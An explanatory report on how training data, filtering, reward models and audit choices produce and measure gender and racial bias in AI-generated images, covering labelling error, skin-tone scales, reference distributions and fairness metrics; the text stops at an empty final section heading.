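# Gender, race and vulnerability in AI-generated images: how training data and evaluation criteria produce representational bias

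## How text-to-image models are made and what representational bias means

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Prompts leave out many details that the model has to supply. The prompt "a doctor at a desk", for example, does not specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour. Representational bias is a systematic skew in how the model fills these gaps, affecting which groups of people appear and in what roles or manner.

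In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) sent the prompt "a person, photorealistic" 400 times to Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, a Google model also known as Nano Banana, and ran face-analysis software on the results. The prompt specifies no gender, race or age, but the software classified 99.0% of the people as women and put their average age at 28.1. Across the 1,600 images that the model produced for this prompt and three similar ones, such as "someone" and "a human being", the software classified 95.9% as white. These labels describe perceived gender and perceived race, since the people in the images don't exist and have no identity to check the labels against. Even so, the pattern is too consistent to be chance variation.

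### From web images to a finished picture

Google has published almost nothing about how it built this model, but other developers have been more open. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds that they describe largely the same method.

Making a text-to-image model starts with collecting a very large set of image–caption pairs. Developers gather most of them from the web, where the caption is often alt text, the short description that a site owner adds to an image for search engines and blind readers. LAION, a family of public datasets of this kind, provided training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. Developers still use LAION. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) lists it among the sources of its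 training set, which also includes synthetic images.

Training data can be skewed because photographs of some groups are more common online than photographs of others. Captions can also introduce bias. If websites label a male surgeon "surgeon" and a female one "woman surgeon", the word "surgeon" alone becomes associated with men, even if there are as many pictures of women. Synthetic images can carry over the biases of the model that generated them.

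Developers then discard much of what they collected. Wu and colleagues report that the team behind HunyuanImage 3.0, a large open model, began with more than 10 billion images and kept less than half. Typical filters remove small or broken files, near-duplicates, images that do not fit their captions, and images that score low on an aesthetic predictor, a model that rates visual appeal. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports keeping only images with more than about a million pixels, an aesthetic score of at least 60 on one scale and a quality score of at least 4.0 on another. Safety filters remove explicit material. OpenAI mentions such filters in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* of September 2026, but does not give thresholds or describe who was in the images it removed.

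None of these rules refers to gender or race, but they can still change the proportions of each group if pictures of one group pass more often than pictures of another. Suppose two groups start with equal numbers of pictures, and a filter passes 50% of the first group's pictures and 40% of the second's. The remaining pictures are split 56% to 44%. A second filter with the same pass rates changes the split to 61% to 39%.

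Many teams now also replace the web captions with longer descriptions written by a vision-language model, which generates text from images. In the training set that includes LAION, these descriptions average about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). This removes some oddities of alt text, but the captioning model now determines whether a description mentions a person's apparent sex or race, and which job it assigns them. *LLaDA-Image* uses another model to delete captions that mention things not in the picture. This check presumably catches a hat that isn't there more easily than a doctor mislabelled as a nurse.

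Both the filters and the image generator need a way to compare words with pictures. For years the standard tool was CLIP, an OpenAI model with two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training adjusts both until each picture's list is close to the list for its own caption and far from the lists for other captions. The closeness of two lists then gives a score for how well any image and text match. Developers have used CLIP to filter data, convert prompts into a form the generator can use, and judge finished images. Newer models are replacing CLIP for converting prompts, and six of the ten reports that Wu and colleagues compared use the Qwen-VL family of vision-language models instead.

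Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, argue that this text encoder is the first place where bias can affect a user's prompt. If the numbers for "doctor" are closer to those for men than to those for women, the generator receives an instruction already skewed toward men. Replacing CLIP with a newer encoder changes the associations, but the newer encoder also learned from human-made text and images.

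The generator itself is, in most systems, a diffusion model. Training takes an image from the filtered set, adds a random amount of visual noise to it, and feeds the noisy version to a network along with the caption. The network outputs an estimate of the noise. The training error is the squared difference between the noise and the estimate:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise, x_t the noisy image, t the noise level, c the caption, and ε_θ the network. Training adjusts the network to make the average error small over the whole dataset. To produce a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until an image is left. Most recent systems use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network learns the direction of a straight path from noise to image. OpenAI says in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025)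 that its older DALL·E was a diffusion model, but that GPT-4o's image generator is autoregressive. An autoregressive model predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text.

All of these methods learn from the same kind of data and reproduce its proportions. If 80% of the training images that fit "a doctor at a desk" show men, a network that fits its data perfectly will produce men about 80% of the time. Smith and colleagues claim that the generator often goes further and exaggerates the skew to reduce its training error. Their survey bases this claim on earlier work and does not test it, and the error formula alone gives no reason to expect exaggeration, since a perfect fit reproduces the data's own mix. They also suspect, without having measured it, that compression contributes. Many models work on a shrunken version of each image to save computing power, and shrinking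 could lose details that were rare in the training data, such as particular skin tones or facial structures.

When someone generates an image, a setting called guidance makes it follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the system pushes the image further in the direction from the second to the first. Wu and colleagues note that guidance also makes images less varied. If the lost variety includes less common kinds of people, guidance could make a majority group appear in nearly every image.

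Before release, developers tune the model, first by training it further on a small set of selected images. According to Wu and colleagues, the longer this training continues, the more the output narrows towards the most frequent patterns in the training data, and images become sharper and more conventional. Developers then tune the model on preference scores. A reward model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number for quality, match to the prompt or human preference, and the developer adjusts the generator to raise that number. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference data for PickScore, a widely used reward model, came from anonymous users of a web app who typed prompts and chose the generated image they liked better. The score can therefore reflect what those users found attractive in a face or body, and the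 images they chose between came from models with their own skews.

The choice of prompts for tuning also matters. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an automatic filter that keeps only prompts that are in fluent English and have enough visual detail for a vivid image. The filter is used because unfiltered prompts made the tuned model worse. But it would probably reject a prompt as bare as "a person", and when a prompt is that bare, the system's defaults determine who appears.

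In many commercial products, a language model first expands the user's short request into a long, detailed prompt like those the generator was trained on, so the generator never receives the user's own words. Wu and colleagues found that good results on short prompts often depend more on this rewriter than on the generator. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stronger version, a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before producing the image. A rewriter that turns "a doctor" into "a grey-haired man in a white coat" determines the doctor's gender before image generation starts, though a rewriter could equally add variety on purpose.

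An outside tester sees only the typed prompt and the final picture, and so cannot tell from the count alone whether Gemini's 99.0% comes from the training images, tuning, a hidden rewriter or several of these.

### Representational harm and the forms of bias

Calling a measured skew harmful requires a further argument about how it affects people. Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives a group's members of opportunities or resources, such as a job, a loan or housing. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that this harm lies in the beliefs and attitudes people form about a group, and so in the group's standing in society. On their account, it affects every member of the group, including people who never use the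 system.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), which concerns language models, treats representational harm as often contributing to allocational harm. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* that police who used an image generator to sketch suspects could end up pursuing the wrong people. But depicting Black people as inherently more criminal, an example from *Fairness in representation* by Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), is a harm whether or not an employer ever acts on it.

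Representational bias takes several forms, and a test for one can miss the others. The simplest is absence, where a group rarely or never appears in images where it reasonably could. Auditors can detect this by counting. Another is stereotyping, where a group appears mostly in certain roles. Women might make up half of all the people a model generates, but nearly all of the nurses and almost none of the surgeons. Auditors can detect this only by comparing counts across prompts.

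Demeaning or sexualised depiction is a bias in how people are shown. Two sets of pictures can contain the same number of women in the same jobs, but one set may show them half-dressed and posing for the camera. To detect this, an auditor has to record clothing, posture and setting as well as who appears. Sameness within a group is a separate kind of bias. A model could show people from a given country in fair numbers and respectful roles, yet give them all the same face, age and traditional costume.

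The first three forms correspond roughly to what Katzman and colleagues call erasing, stereotyping and demeaning, in a study of software that labels photographs. Sameness has no counterpart in their scheme, perhaps because labelling software does not invent the people it labels. Their remaining category is reifying, or treating social groups as natural and fixed. Audits may do this themselves, since an auditor who sorts synthetic faces into "male" and "female" relies on the idea that gender is visible. Katzman and colleagues also warn that a remedy for one harm can cause another. For instance, a filter against pornographic images that demean women may also remove harmless images associated with a particular group, which helps to erase that group.

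### Vulnerability

In this report, vulnerability means being shown as poor, ill, disabled, displaced, abused or in need of help. The term describes how people are depicted, not how vulnerable any real group is.

The roles in which a group is shown need separate treatment because a headcount can hide bias in them. In a hypothetical audit of 100 pictures of doctors and 100 of homeless people, a minority that makes up 30% of the country's population appears in 5 of the doctor pictures and 55 of the homeless ones. That is 60 pictures out of 200, or 30%, so an auditor who looked only at the total would find nothing wrong. Adding more pictures of the group might not help either, if they showed beggars and patients.

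An auditor can test for this by naming the condition ("a poor person") and counting which groups appear, or by naming the group ("an African family") and recording how often the pictures suggest poverty. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. The 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed include both approaches, but the field has concentrated on jobs. Of the 32 papers on gender, 23 examined occupations and only one examined power, meaning who appears as the boss and who as the assistant. Even a correct count leaves out how people are portrayed, because a wheelchair user on the way to work and one waiting to be fed are both counted simply as disabled people.

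### Two senses of "evaluation criteria"

"Evaluation criteria" can refer to the standards by which auditors call a model biased, such as equal shares for each group or a match with labour statistics. It can also refer to the scores by which developers judge image quality. CLIPScore uses CLIP to rate how well a picture fits its prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor applies a simple formula to CLIP's numbers to rate a picture's appeal, regardless of the prompt. Reward models such as PickScore also produce scores of this kind. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, developers use such scores to filter training data, tune models, pick the best of several candidate images and compare one model with another.

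Developers use quality scores to shape a model, so a preference hidden in a score can be a cause of the bias that auditors later find, normally once the model is built. Developers and auditors sometimes use the same tool. Several audits in Wan and colleagues' survey used CLIP to label the gender or race of generated people, though developers may also have used CLIP to help select the training images.

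A model can score well on quality and badly in an audit because the two measure different things. Developers do not always publish both. In its 2025 addendum for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported the gender, race and skin tone of people generated from prompts such as "a doctor", but said its data did not imply a single "correct" balance. The safety tests in OpenAI's September 2026 card cover sexual content, hate, violence and other breaches of policy, but include no figures on who appears when the prompt does not specify.

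## How an audit decides that a model is biased

To audit a text-to-image model, a researcher generates many pictures from fixed prompts, sorts the people in them into groups, and compares the size of each group with a reference distribution. The reference is the mix the researcher treats as the standard, such as equal numbers of men and women. The researcher's choices at each step can change whether the model is judged biased.

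### Prompts and sample size

Most audits use prompts made by filling a blank in a fixed sentence. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 100 prompts such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", covering 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and 30 activities, objects and places. For each prompt, they divided the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women by the total, then averaged the results. The score is 0 if every prompt gives an even split and 1 if every prompt gives only one gender. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.75 across all the prompts but 0.91 on professions alone, so an audit that covered only professions would have rated the same model as more biased.

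The prompt's wording also affects what an auditor can measure. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) ends every prompt with a request for a plain ID photo of one person with a neutral expression and a clean background. This format makes faces easier to label, but it removes the posture and setting that might make a picture demeaning.

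The number of images matters because each image is a random draw. If a model produces women with probability p, then in about 95% of runs the share of women among n images will be within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When p is near 50%, the margin is about 22 points with 20 images, 10 points with 100 and 3 points with 1,000. Mucher and colleagues list earlier audits that used between 6 and 10,000 images per prompt. With 6 images the margin is roughly 40 points, which is too wide to show much about any single prompt, though the average over a thousand prompts may still be informative. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of 8,100 images, uses a margin of 9.8 points. It labels 16 of its 80 combinations of job and model as only indicative because they fell within that distance of an even split.

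Some bias scores still contain chance error after they are averaged over many prompts. The score that Lyu and colleagues use ignores the sign of each difference, so a chance surplus of men on one prompt cannot cancel a chance surplus of women on another. A model that drew men and women with equal probability would still score about 0.18 with 20 images per prompt, and about 0.38 with four.

### Labelling gender and race

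Auditors usually treat the judgement of human raters as correct. Two annotators labelled the 6,000 images that Lyu and colleagues generated, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Race seems harder to agree on. Mucher and colleagues report that two members of the team behind the ID-photo prompts reached a kappa of 0.79 on a sample of 300 images.

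Some images cannot be labelled. Lyu and colleagues found no person, several people, or a hidden face in about 12% of their images. Women made up 24% of all the images but 28% of those with a clear gender, so the result depends on whether an auditor includes the unclear images in the total. The annotators also classed an image as low-quality if they could not agree on the person's gender, so androgynous-looking people could be left out of the count.

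The omission of non-binary people is a larger gap. The seven automatic tools in that study recognise only men and women, so its analysis uses only those two categories. An audit of this kind cannot show that a model never depicts non-binary people, because it has no category for them. Adding a third label would not fully solve the problem, since nobody can tell from a face whether someone is non-binary.

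Labelling images by hand is slow, so most audits use software. Some tools are classifiers trained specifically to label faces. Others are general models, such as CLIP, which compares images with text, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about images. Lyu and colleagues checked seven tools against their hand labels, and the table shows five of those tools.

| Tool | Type | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
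|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Image–text matching | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| BLIP-2 | Vision-language model | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| FairFace | Face classifier | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| MiVOLO | Gender classifier | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| Face++ | Commercial face service | 98.1% | 77.1% |

All seven tools mislabelled women more often than men. A tool that labelled clear images accurately could still estimate bias poorly. One version of CLIP discards any image it labels with less than 90% confidence. It labelled 98% of the remaining images correctly, but it discarded 81% of the usable ones and overstated the bias of a model called Dreamlike Photoreal by 27%. Dreamlike was the least biased of the three generators, but this tool ranked it second. Part of the error may be the small-sample effect described above, since only three or four images per prompt would have been left. The best results came from the team's own tool,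 which uses a face detector to remove unusable images and CLIP to label the rest. Its bias scores were within about 1% of those from hand labels.

Software labels race less accurately than gender. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA, a vision-language model, on real photographs from the dataset behind FairFace. LLaVA labelled gender correctly for 95% of women and 97% of men, but it labelled race correctly only 56% of the time. Its accuracy on race was 99% for East Asian faces, but only 24% for Latino, 22% for Middle Eastern and 8% for Southeast Asian faces. An audit that relied on such labels could report that an image generator never shows Southeast Asian people when the labelling tool had mislabelled them as East Asian.

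*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives a more favourable result. It compares FairFace, CLIP and another face classifier, DeepFace, on 1,832 generated faces and finds strong agreement between every pair, with kappas from 0.85 to 1.00. But the faces came from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", and such explicit prompts may well produce typical faces that are easy to classify. The three tools can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

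Some teams adapt a general model to the task. *BiasIG* (2026) trains a small vision-language model further on FairFace photographs, uses it to label sex, race and age in turn, and discards an image if the model repeatedly returns "unknown". Mucher and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training. Its average kappa with their two human raters was 0.72, not far below the raters' agreement with each other. For the Hispanic category, though, agreement among all three was only 0.46, mostly because one chose Hispanic where another chose white. Hispanic people can have any skin colour or features, so there may be no correct answer.

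### How labelling errors change the count

Suppose a tool labels 10% of women as men and 2% of men as women, which is close to CLIP's performance in the table. If half of the people in a set of images are women, the tool will report

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.46

or 46% women. An auditor could take those four missing points for bias in the generator. The direction of the error depends on the true share. If only 5% of the people are women, the tool reports 6.4%, because there are so many men to mislabel. With these error rates the two kinds of mistake cancel out at about 17% women. Above that the tool reports too few women, and below it too many.

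An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

true share = (reported share − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the proportion of women whom the tool labels correctly and f is the proportion of men whom it labels as women. In the example, (0.46 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) gives back 0.50. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses this correction and calls it the "adjusted count method". *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies it to speakers in council meetings. It would work equally well for images. However, dividing by 0.88 enlarges the sampling margin from 10 points to about 11. The values of t and f also have to hold for the images being audited. If a tool is worse at recognising women in helmets than women in office clothes, a single correction will be wrong for both firefighters and secretaries.

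A large skew can be evidence of bias even when labelling errors are left uncorrected. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that 76.4% of the people depicted were men, and argues that labelling errors could not plausibly explain the distance from 50%. To make an even split look like this, the tool would have to mislabel more than half of all women. One of the seven tools that Lyu and colleagues tested was that bad, recognising only 37% of women, so the argument depends on checking the tool. The check on DeepFace, the tool used here, was small but reassuring, as its labels matched one human reviewer's on 48 of 50 images.

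Comparisons between prompts are more reliable than single percentages, because a constant error affects the results for both prompts. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses this reasoning to defend a 13.9-point difference in attractiveness labels between angry and neutral faces. The labelling tool made mistakes on 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones, but these mistakes could explain the difference only if they also varied with the emotion.

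### Skin-tone scales

Some auditors measure skin tone instead of race, or alongside it. The two measures can give different impressions of the same pictures, as in Balestri's audit of unspecified people. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, prefer skin tone because it is visible in an image, whereas racial categories vary between societies and cannot be reliably judged from appearance. They also warn that race labels and skin tones do not correspond exactly, so a set of images could meet a racial target and still show mostly light-skinned people.

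The Fitzpatrick scale is the oldest in common use. Dermatologists designed it to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It began with four types, and the two darkest, V and VI, came later. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) notes that critics still find the scale weighted towards light skin. The paper tests an alternative, the ten-point Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk designed to cover a wider range.

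Schumann and colleagues tested Monk's ten-point scale on 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting. Raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana gave 25 ratings per image. The median rating was within one point of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people. That margin is generous, since random guesses would fall within it about 28% of the time, but 18 out of 19 is still far better than guessing. Ratings differed by region. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India tended to rate one person 3 to 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. For difficult images, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten raters, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

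A finer scale does not by itself make raters more consistent. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked 165 people to rate images using either scale. The order of the shades and the type of image affected how well raters agreed, but the choice of scale made no significant difference. *Skin Deep* also reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that used skin-tone labels and found only nine that described the labelling process in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported the resulting mix of skin tones.

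Software can measure colour from the pixels, but it has difficulty telling dark skin from dim lighting. Matching each face to the nearest shade on a scale also distorts the result. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFELM*, show that points 5 and 6 of the Monk scale cover so much of the colour space that the method assigns faces of many tones to them. On a set of synthetic faces with human labels, its precision was 0.36, even when a match one point off counted as correct. A classifier that also used facial structure reached 0.90, although it was trained on other images from the same collection.

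Mucher and colleagues record skin lightness as a number from 0 to 100, which avoids having to choose categories, but lighting can still affect the measurement. Nizam and Davis classify their images on the Fitzpatrick scale, then repeat the analysis on the Monk scale and get consistent results. Repeating the analysis is an easy way to check that a finding does not depend on the categories, though misleading lighting would cause errors on both scales.

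### Choosing a reference distribution

Once the auditor has a count, they must choose what to compare it with. Suppose that 30 of 100 images of "a software developer" show women, and that women make up 20% of software developers and appear in 40% of the matching training images. The last column shows the count corrected with the error rates used above, which raises the share of women from 30% to about 32%.

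| Reference | Women in reference | Gap | Gap after label correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −20 points | −18 points |
| Workforce | 20% | +10 points | +12 points |
| Training data | 40% | −10 points | −8 points |

The model shows too few women by one standard and too many by another. Before the correction, the sampling margin is about 9 points, and all three gaps are larger than that. After the correction, the margin is about 10 points, and the shortfall against the training data can no longer be distinguished from chance.

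Equal shares are the most common standard for gender. They require no outside data and don't treat existing inequality as correct. They suit a prompt such as "a person", which gives no reason to favor any group, but are harder to justify when a prompt does give a reason. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) mentions Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Jin and colleagues apply equal shares to "a convict" and count the predominance of men as bias, although most real prisoners are men. For race, a group's equal share also depends on how many categories the auditor uses, falling from 25% with four categories to 14% with seven.

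Labour and census figures give auditors an external benchmark, which can show when a model exaggerates an inequality. Lyu and colleagues cite a Bloomberg investigation in which women made up about 3% of the judges in Stable Diffusion's images, compared with 34% of US judges. Smith and colleagues cite another audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. However, the result depends on which population the auditor chooses. A model that generates too many Asian faces for the United States may generate too few for the world, and *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* compares its results with the world population. For some prompts, such as "a smiling person", no figures exist. A model could also match the statistics exactly and still reproduce the effects of past exclusion. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues ask whether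 a model should repeat that figure or depict a more equal profession.

Image search results can supply a reference where official statistics do not. Jung and colleagues used the top 100 Google Images results as the standard for "a computer programmer for the ENIAC", an early American computer whose six programmers were all women. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew mostly men, and its distance from the search results was 0.69. FairDiffusion, a method that balances men and women, came within 0.03 of an even split but was still 0.32 from the search results, so a method designed for equality can fail to reflect history. The search results were also an imperfect reference. If every result had been counted as a woman, an even split would have been at least 0.5 away, so either the results included a fair number of men or the software labelled some of the women as men. Search results also come from the same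 web that supplies training images, and a ranking system chooses their order.

An audit can compare the proportions in a model's images with those in its training data. A match suggests that the model reproduced what it learned, and a mismatch suggests that a later stage changed the proportions. Neither result shows that the proportions are acceptable, because the data may already be skewed. Outsiders often cannot make this comparison because many developers keep their data private.

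### Formulas and pass marks

The simplest measure is the parity gap. For a group g, it is the group's share of the images minus an equal share, where K is the number of groups:

parity gap = p_g − 1/K

With more than two groups, auditors often want one number for the whole mix. Total variation distance adds up the differences between the output P and the reference Q across all groups and halves the sum:

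TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The result ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes that share no groups. It equals the share of images that would have to change group for the mix to match the reference. In the software-developer example, it is 0.20 against equal shares, the same size as the parity gap. It ignores direction, so it cannot show which group is underrepresented.

Amplification compares the skew in the output with the skew in the training data. For two groups, one version is:

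amplification = |p_output − ½| − |p_training − ½|

In the invented example, the amplification is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Smith and colleagues cite a real case in which women were 25% of the engineers in the training data but about 10% of those in the output, an amplification of about 15 percentage points. Researchers dispute how much of such a gap the generator itself causes.

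None of these formulas sets the size of gap at which a model fails. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", which measures the distance from an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which also sets a limit on acceptable distance. They found that most studies measure only target fairness. A developer can then claim to have achieved fairness after any reduction in the gap.

In INFELM, a test by Jin and colleagues, a model passes if its bias score is below 0.2. The score adds up how far each group's share of the images is from an equal share, then divides by the largest possible total, so 0 means equal shares and 1 means the most extreme skew. They tested nine models on 246 prompts from six areas, including jobs, wealth, education and crime, with 100 images per prompt. No model passed, and the average score was 0.64 for gender and 0.59 for skin tone. DALL-E 3 had the best gender score,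 0.36, and Openjourney v4 had the best skin-tone score, 0.44.

The limit adapts the "four-fifths rule", under which a group counts as substantially different if its number is less than four-fifths of another's. The adaptation is more lenient than the original because it allows a group to be 20% above or below its expected share. A split of 40 women to 60 men is therefore borderline, even though 40 is only two-thirds of 60. For skin tone, the limit may be too strict for the sample size. With five groups, each should make up between 16% and 24% of the images, but in a sample of 100 images from a single prompt, a perfectly balanced model would miss that range for any given group about a quarter of the time. Neither problem changes the overall verdict, because the models' average scores are far above the limit, but both would matter for a model that came close to passing.

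### A method based on names, jobs and places

Mucher and colleagues designed a different kind of audit that draws on US anti-discrimination law. Courts and regulators there often lack direct evidence that an employer or lender considered race, so they look at whether treatment depends on something correlated with race, like a surname or neighbourhood. Mucher and colleagues put these proxies into prompts, such as "a person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Charles", and compare the resulting images with US Census Bureau data.

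The legal background also explains why the paper sets no target. The paper argues that a public body that required a company to meet racial quotas in its images might be unconstitutionally compelling speech. A requirement to disclose measurements would be easier to defend.

They tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs. Each model received 50 occupations, 50 surnames and 50 places, with 100 images per prompt, or 45,000 images in all. These are the average total variation distances from the census figures:

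| Model | Occupations | Surnames | Places | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

A distance of 0.31 means that nearly a third of the images would have to show someone from a different group for the set to match the census. If 100 images were drawn at random from a mix like the US population's, chance alone would produce a distance of only about 0.06.

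Flux and Imagen tie overall but differ in the details. All three models generally showed fewer Black people than the census figures. Imagen produced only 172 images that the software labelled as Black, about 1% of its total, and it fell short of the census on every prompt where the Black share was above 5%. All three models did well on names with a clear national origin, with distances below 0.1 for "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim". They produced too few Black people for surnames such as "Charles", which many Black Americans have, and an audit limited to occupations would have missed this.

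Stable Diffusion's images were the furthest from US demographics, but they had the widest range of skin tones and the darkest on average. Their mean lightness for people labelled Black was 31.5, compared with 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. Ranking the models only by distance from US demographics would put the model with the most varied skin tones last. Its racial mix, which included many Asian people, was also closer to the world's than to the US population's.

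The averages also depend on the prompts, which use the places, names and jobs with the highest representation of each racial group. The 0.31 figure is therefore not an estimate of how far Flux departs from the census on ordinary requests. The weak labels for Hispanic people affect every distance in the table as well.

### Checking several groups at once

A model can pass separate tests for gender and race and still leave out entire groups. Suppose 50 of 100 images show white women and 50 show Black men. Half the people shown are women and half are Black, but none are Black women. The total variation distance between this set and an equal mix of the four race and gender combinations is 0.5.

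Jung and colleagues use a measure called multi-group proportional representation to find gaps of this kind. The auditor chooses a set C of questions about a person, such as "is this a woman?" or "is this an older Asian man?". The measure finds the question whose average answer differs most between the generated images G and the reference R:

MPR = max over c in C of |average of c in G − average of c in R|

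If each question can combine up to k attributes, the measure equals twice the largest total variation distance for any set of k attributes. In the example above, it is 0 for questions about one attribute and 1 for questions about two. The measure also identifies the combination of attributes that produces the largest distance, which a single overall distance does not.

Across seven occupations, FairDiffusion reduced the average bias score from 1.18 to 0.27 when only gender was counted. When age and race were also counted, the score fell only from 1.89 to 1.32. An audit of gender alone would have missed most of the remaining bias.

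The reference can be any data with known group labels, such as a balanced set of photographs or census data. For the prompt "a person with a disability", Jung and colleagues took figures on disability and race from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and used BLIP-2 to detect wheelchairs in the images. They found that all three Stable Diffusion versions they tested showed too many wheelchair users relative to people with other disabilities.

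More detailed questions require more images. With 27 attributes, there are more than seven billion possible combinations, and no audit could generate enough images to cover them all. Because the measure is the largest gap found, it will also reflect chance differences if the auditor asks many questions about few images. Jung and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each experiment and recommend simpler questions when there are many attributes.

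### What a headcount misses

Even a correct count of every combination reveals little about what the people are doing. Smith and colleagues mention that models given prompts such as "boy feeding woman" tend to draw the woman feeding the boy, which a count would not detect because the picture still contains one boy and one woman.

Another omission is how much the people within a group look alike. Mucher and colleagues converted each picture into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. In all three models, people labelled Black resembled one another more than members of other racial groups did. The effect was especially large for the darkest faces from Imagen, whose average similarity was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for faces of medium lightness. The 0.41 average comes from only 40 images, which also indicates how rarely Imagen produced dark-skinned faces.

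*Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for measuring gender bias published between 2023 and 2025. Of the 38 methods, 28 begin by assigning a gender to the people in the images. Three compare numerical representations of whole images, which can pick up differences in background and composition. The other seven use the images for a further task, such as testing whether a nudity detector flags women more often than men.

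To help auditors choose among these, Luna and colleagues propose a form called a THUMB card. It records where a model will be used, how bias might appear there, which harms could follow and which measurements would detect them. They list five kinds of harm:

- skewed or missing representation
- stereotyping
- degrading portrayal
- worse performance for one gender
- effects on decisions or opportunities

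Three sample cards are based on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. The high-risk card covers police sketches. A model that draws a man whenever a witness leaves out the suspect's gender could mislead an investigation, so this card includes all three types of measurement and checks that the results hold across different prompts. The second card covers public communication in media and health. One risk here is that the model follows a request for a woman doctor less faithfully than the same request for a man. An auditor might measure this with CLIPScore, though such scores can themselves be biased. The third card, for classroom and creative images, starts with simple counts and adds tests for sexualised images where relevant to the use.

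The cards make an auditor explain why a measurement suits a particular use, which a general bias score does not require. So far they cover only gender, and nobody has tested them in a working audit. They also don't specify how large a gap is acceptable at each risk level, so two auditors could fill in the same card and still disagree about whether the model passes.

### Whether any reference is neutral

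All of these methods need a standard of comparison, and some researchers argue that no standard is neutral. Smith and colleagues point out that using equal shares as the standard assumes that equal numbers are fair, while using real-world statistics assumes that matching current proportions is fair. They found that most studies defend neither assumption. They also warn that a model can reach a 50–50 split and still serve one group badly, for example by drawing its members less accurately.

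One reply is to make the choice explicit and test only whether the model meets it. Nizam and Davis let the user choose a target, such as equal skin tones or the workforce of a particular country. They then add up the squared differences between the target shares q and the observed shares p:

alignment error = Σ (p_i − q_i)²

*FairGen* (2025), a method for controlling who appears in generated images, likewise lets the definition of a fair mix depend on the use. This makes disagreements easier to see but does not resolve them. A user could set a target of 95% white men and get a perfect score. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that their system does not prevent biased targets.

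Mucher and colleagues report how a model's images differ from census data and leave schools or public bodies to interpret the differences. But using US census categories is already a choice, and readers will tend to see a large difference from the census data as a fault. Jung and colleagues let the reference vary with the prompt, so a model isn't penalized for drawing only men when asked for a 2022 World Cup footballer. This works well for prompts about documented events but helps less with "a software developer", where people disagree about whether the present workforce should be the reference at all.

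Smith and colleagues ask auditors to justify the target, explain what it sacrifices and state in advance how much deviation they will accept. This is the most demanding reply, and probably the most useful when a developer claims that a model is fair. The weaker claim that a model is skewed sometimes needs no agreed reference. Women made up 3% of the judges in the images, far below both an equal share and the actual 34%, so both standards lead to the same criticism. For the invented software developers, the two standards lead to opposite criticisms, so an auditor should report both gaps.

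## Gender and race in images of unspecified people

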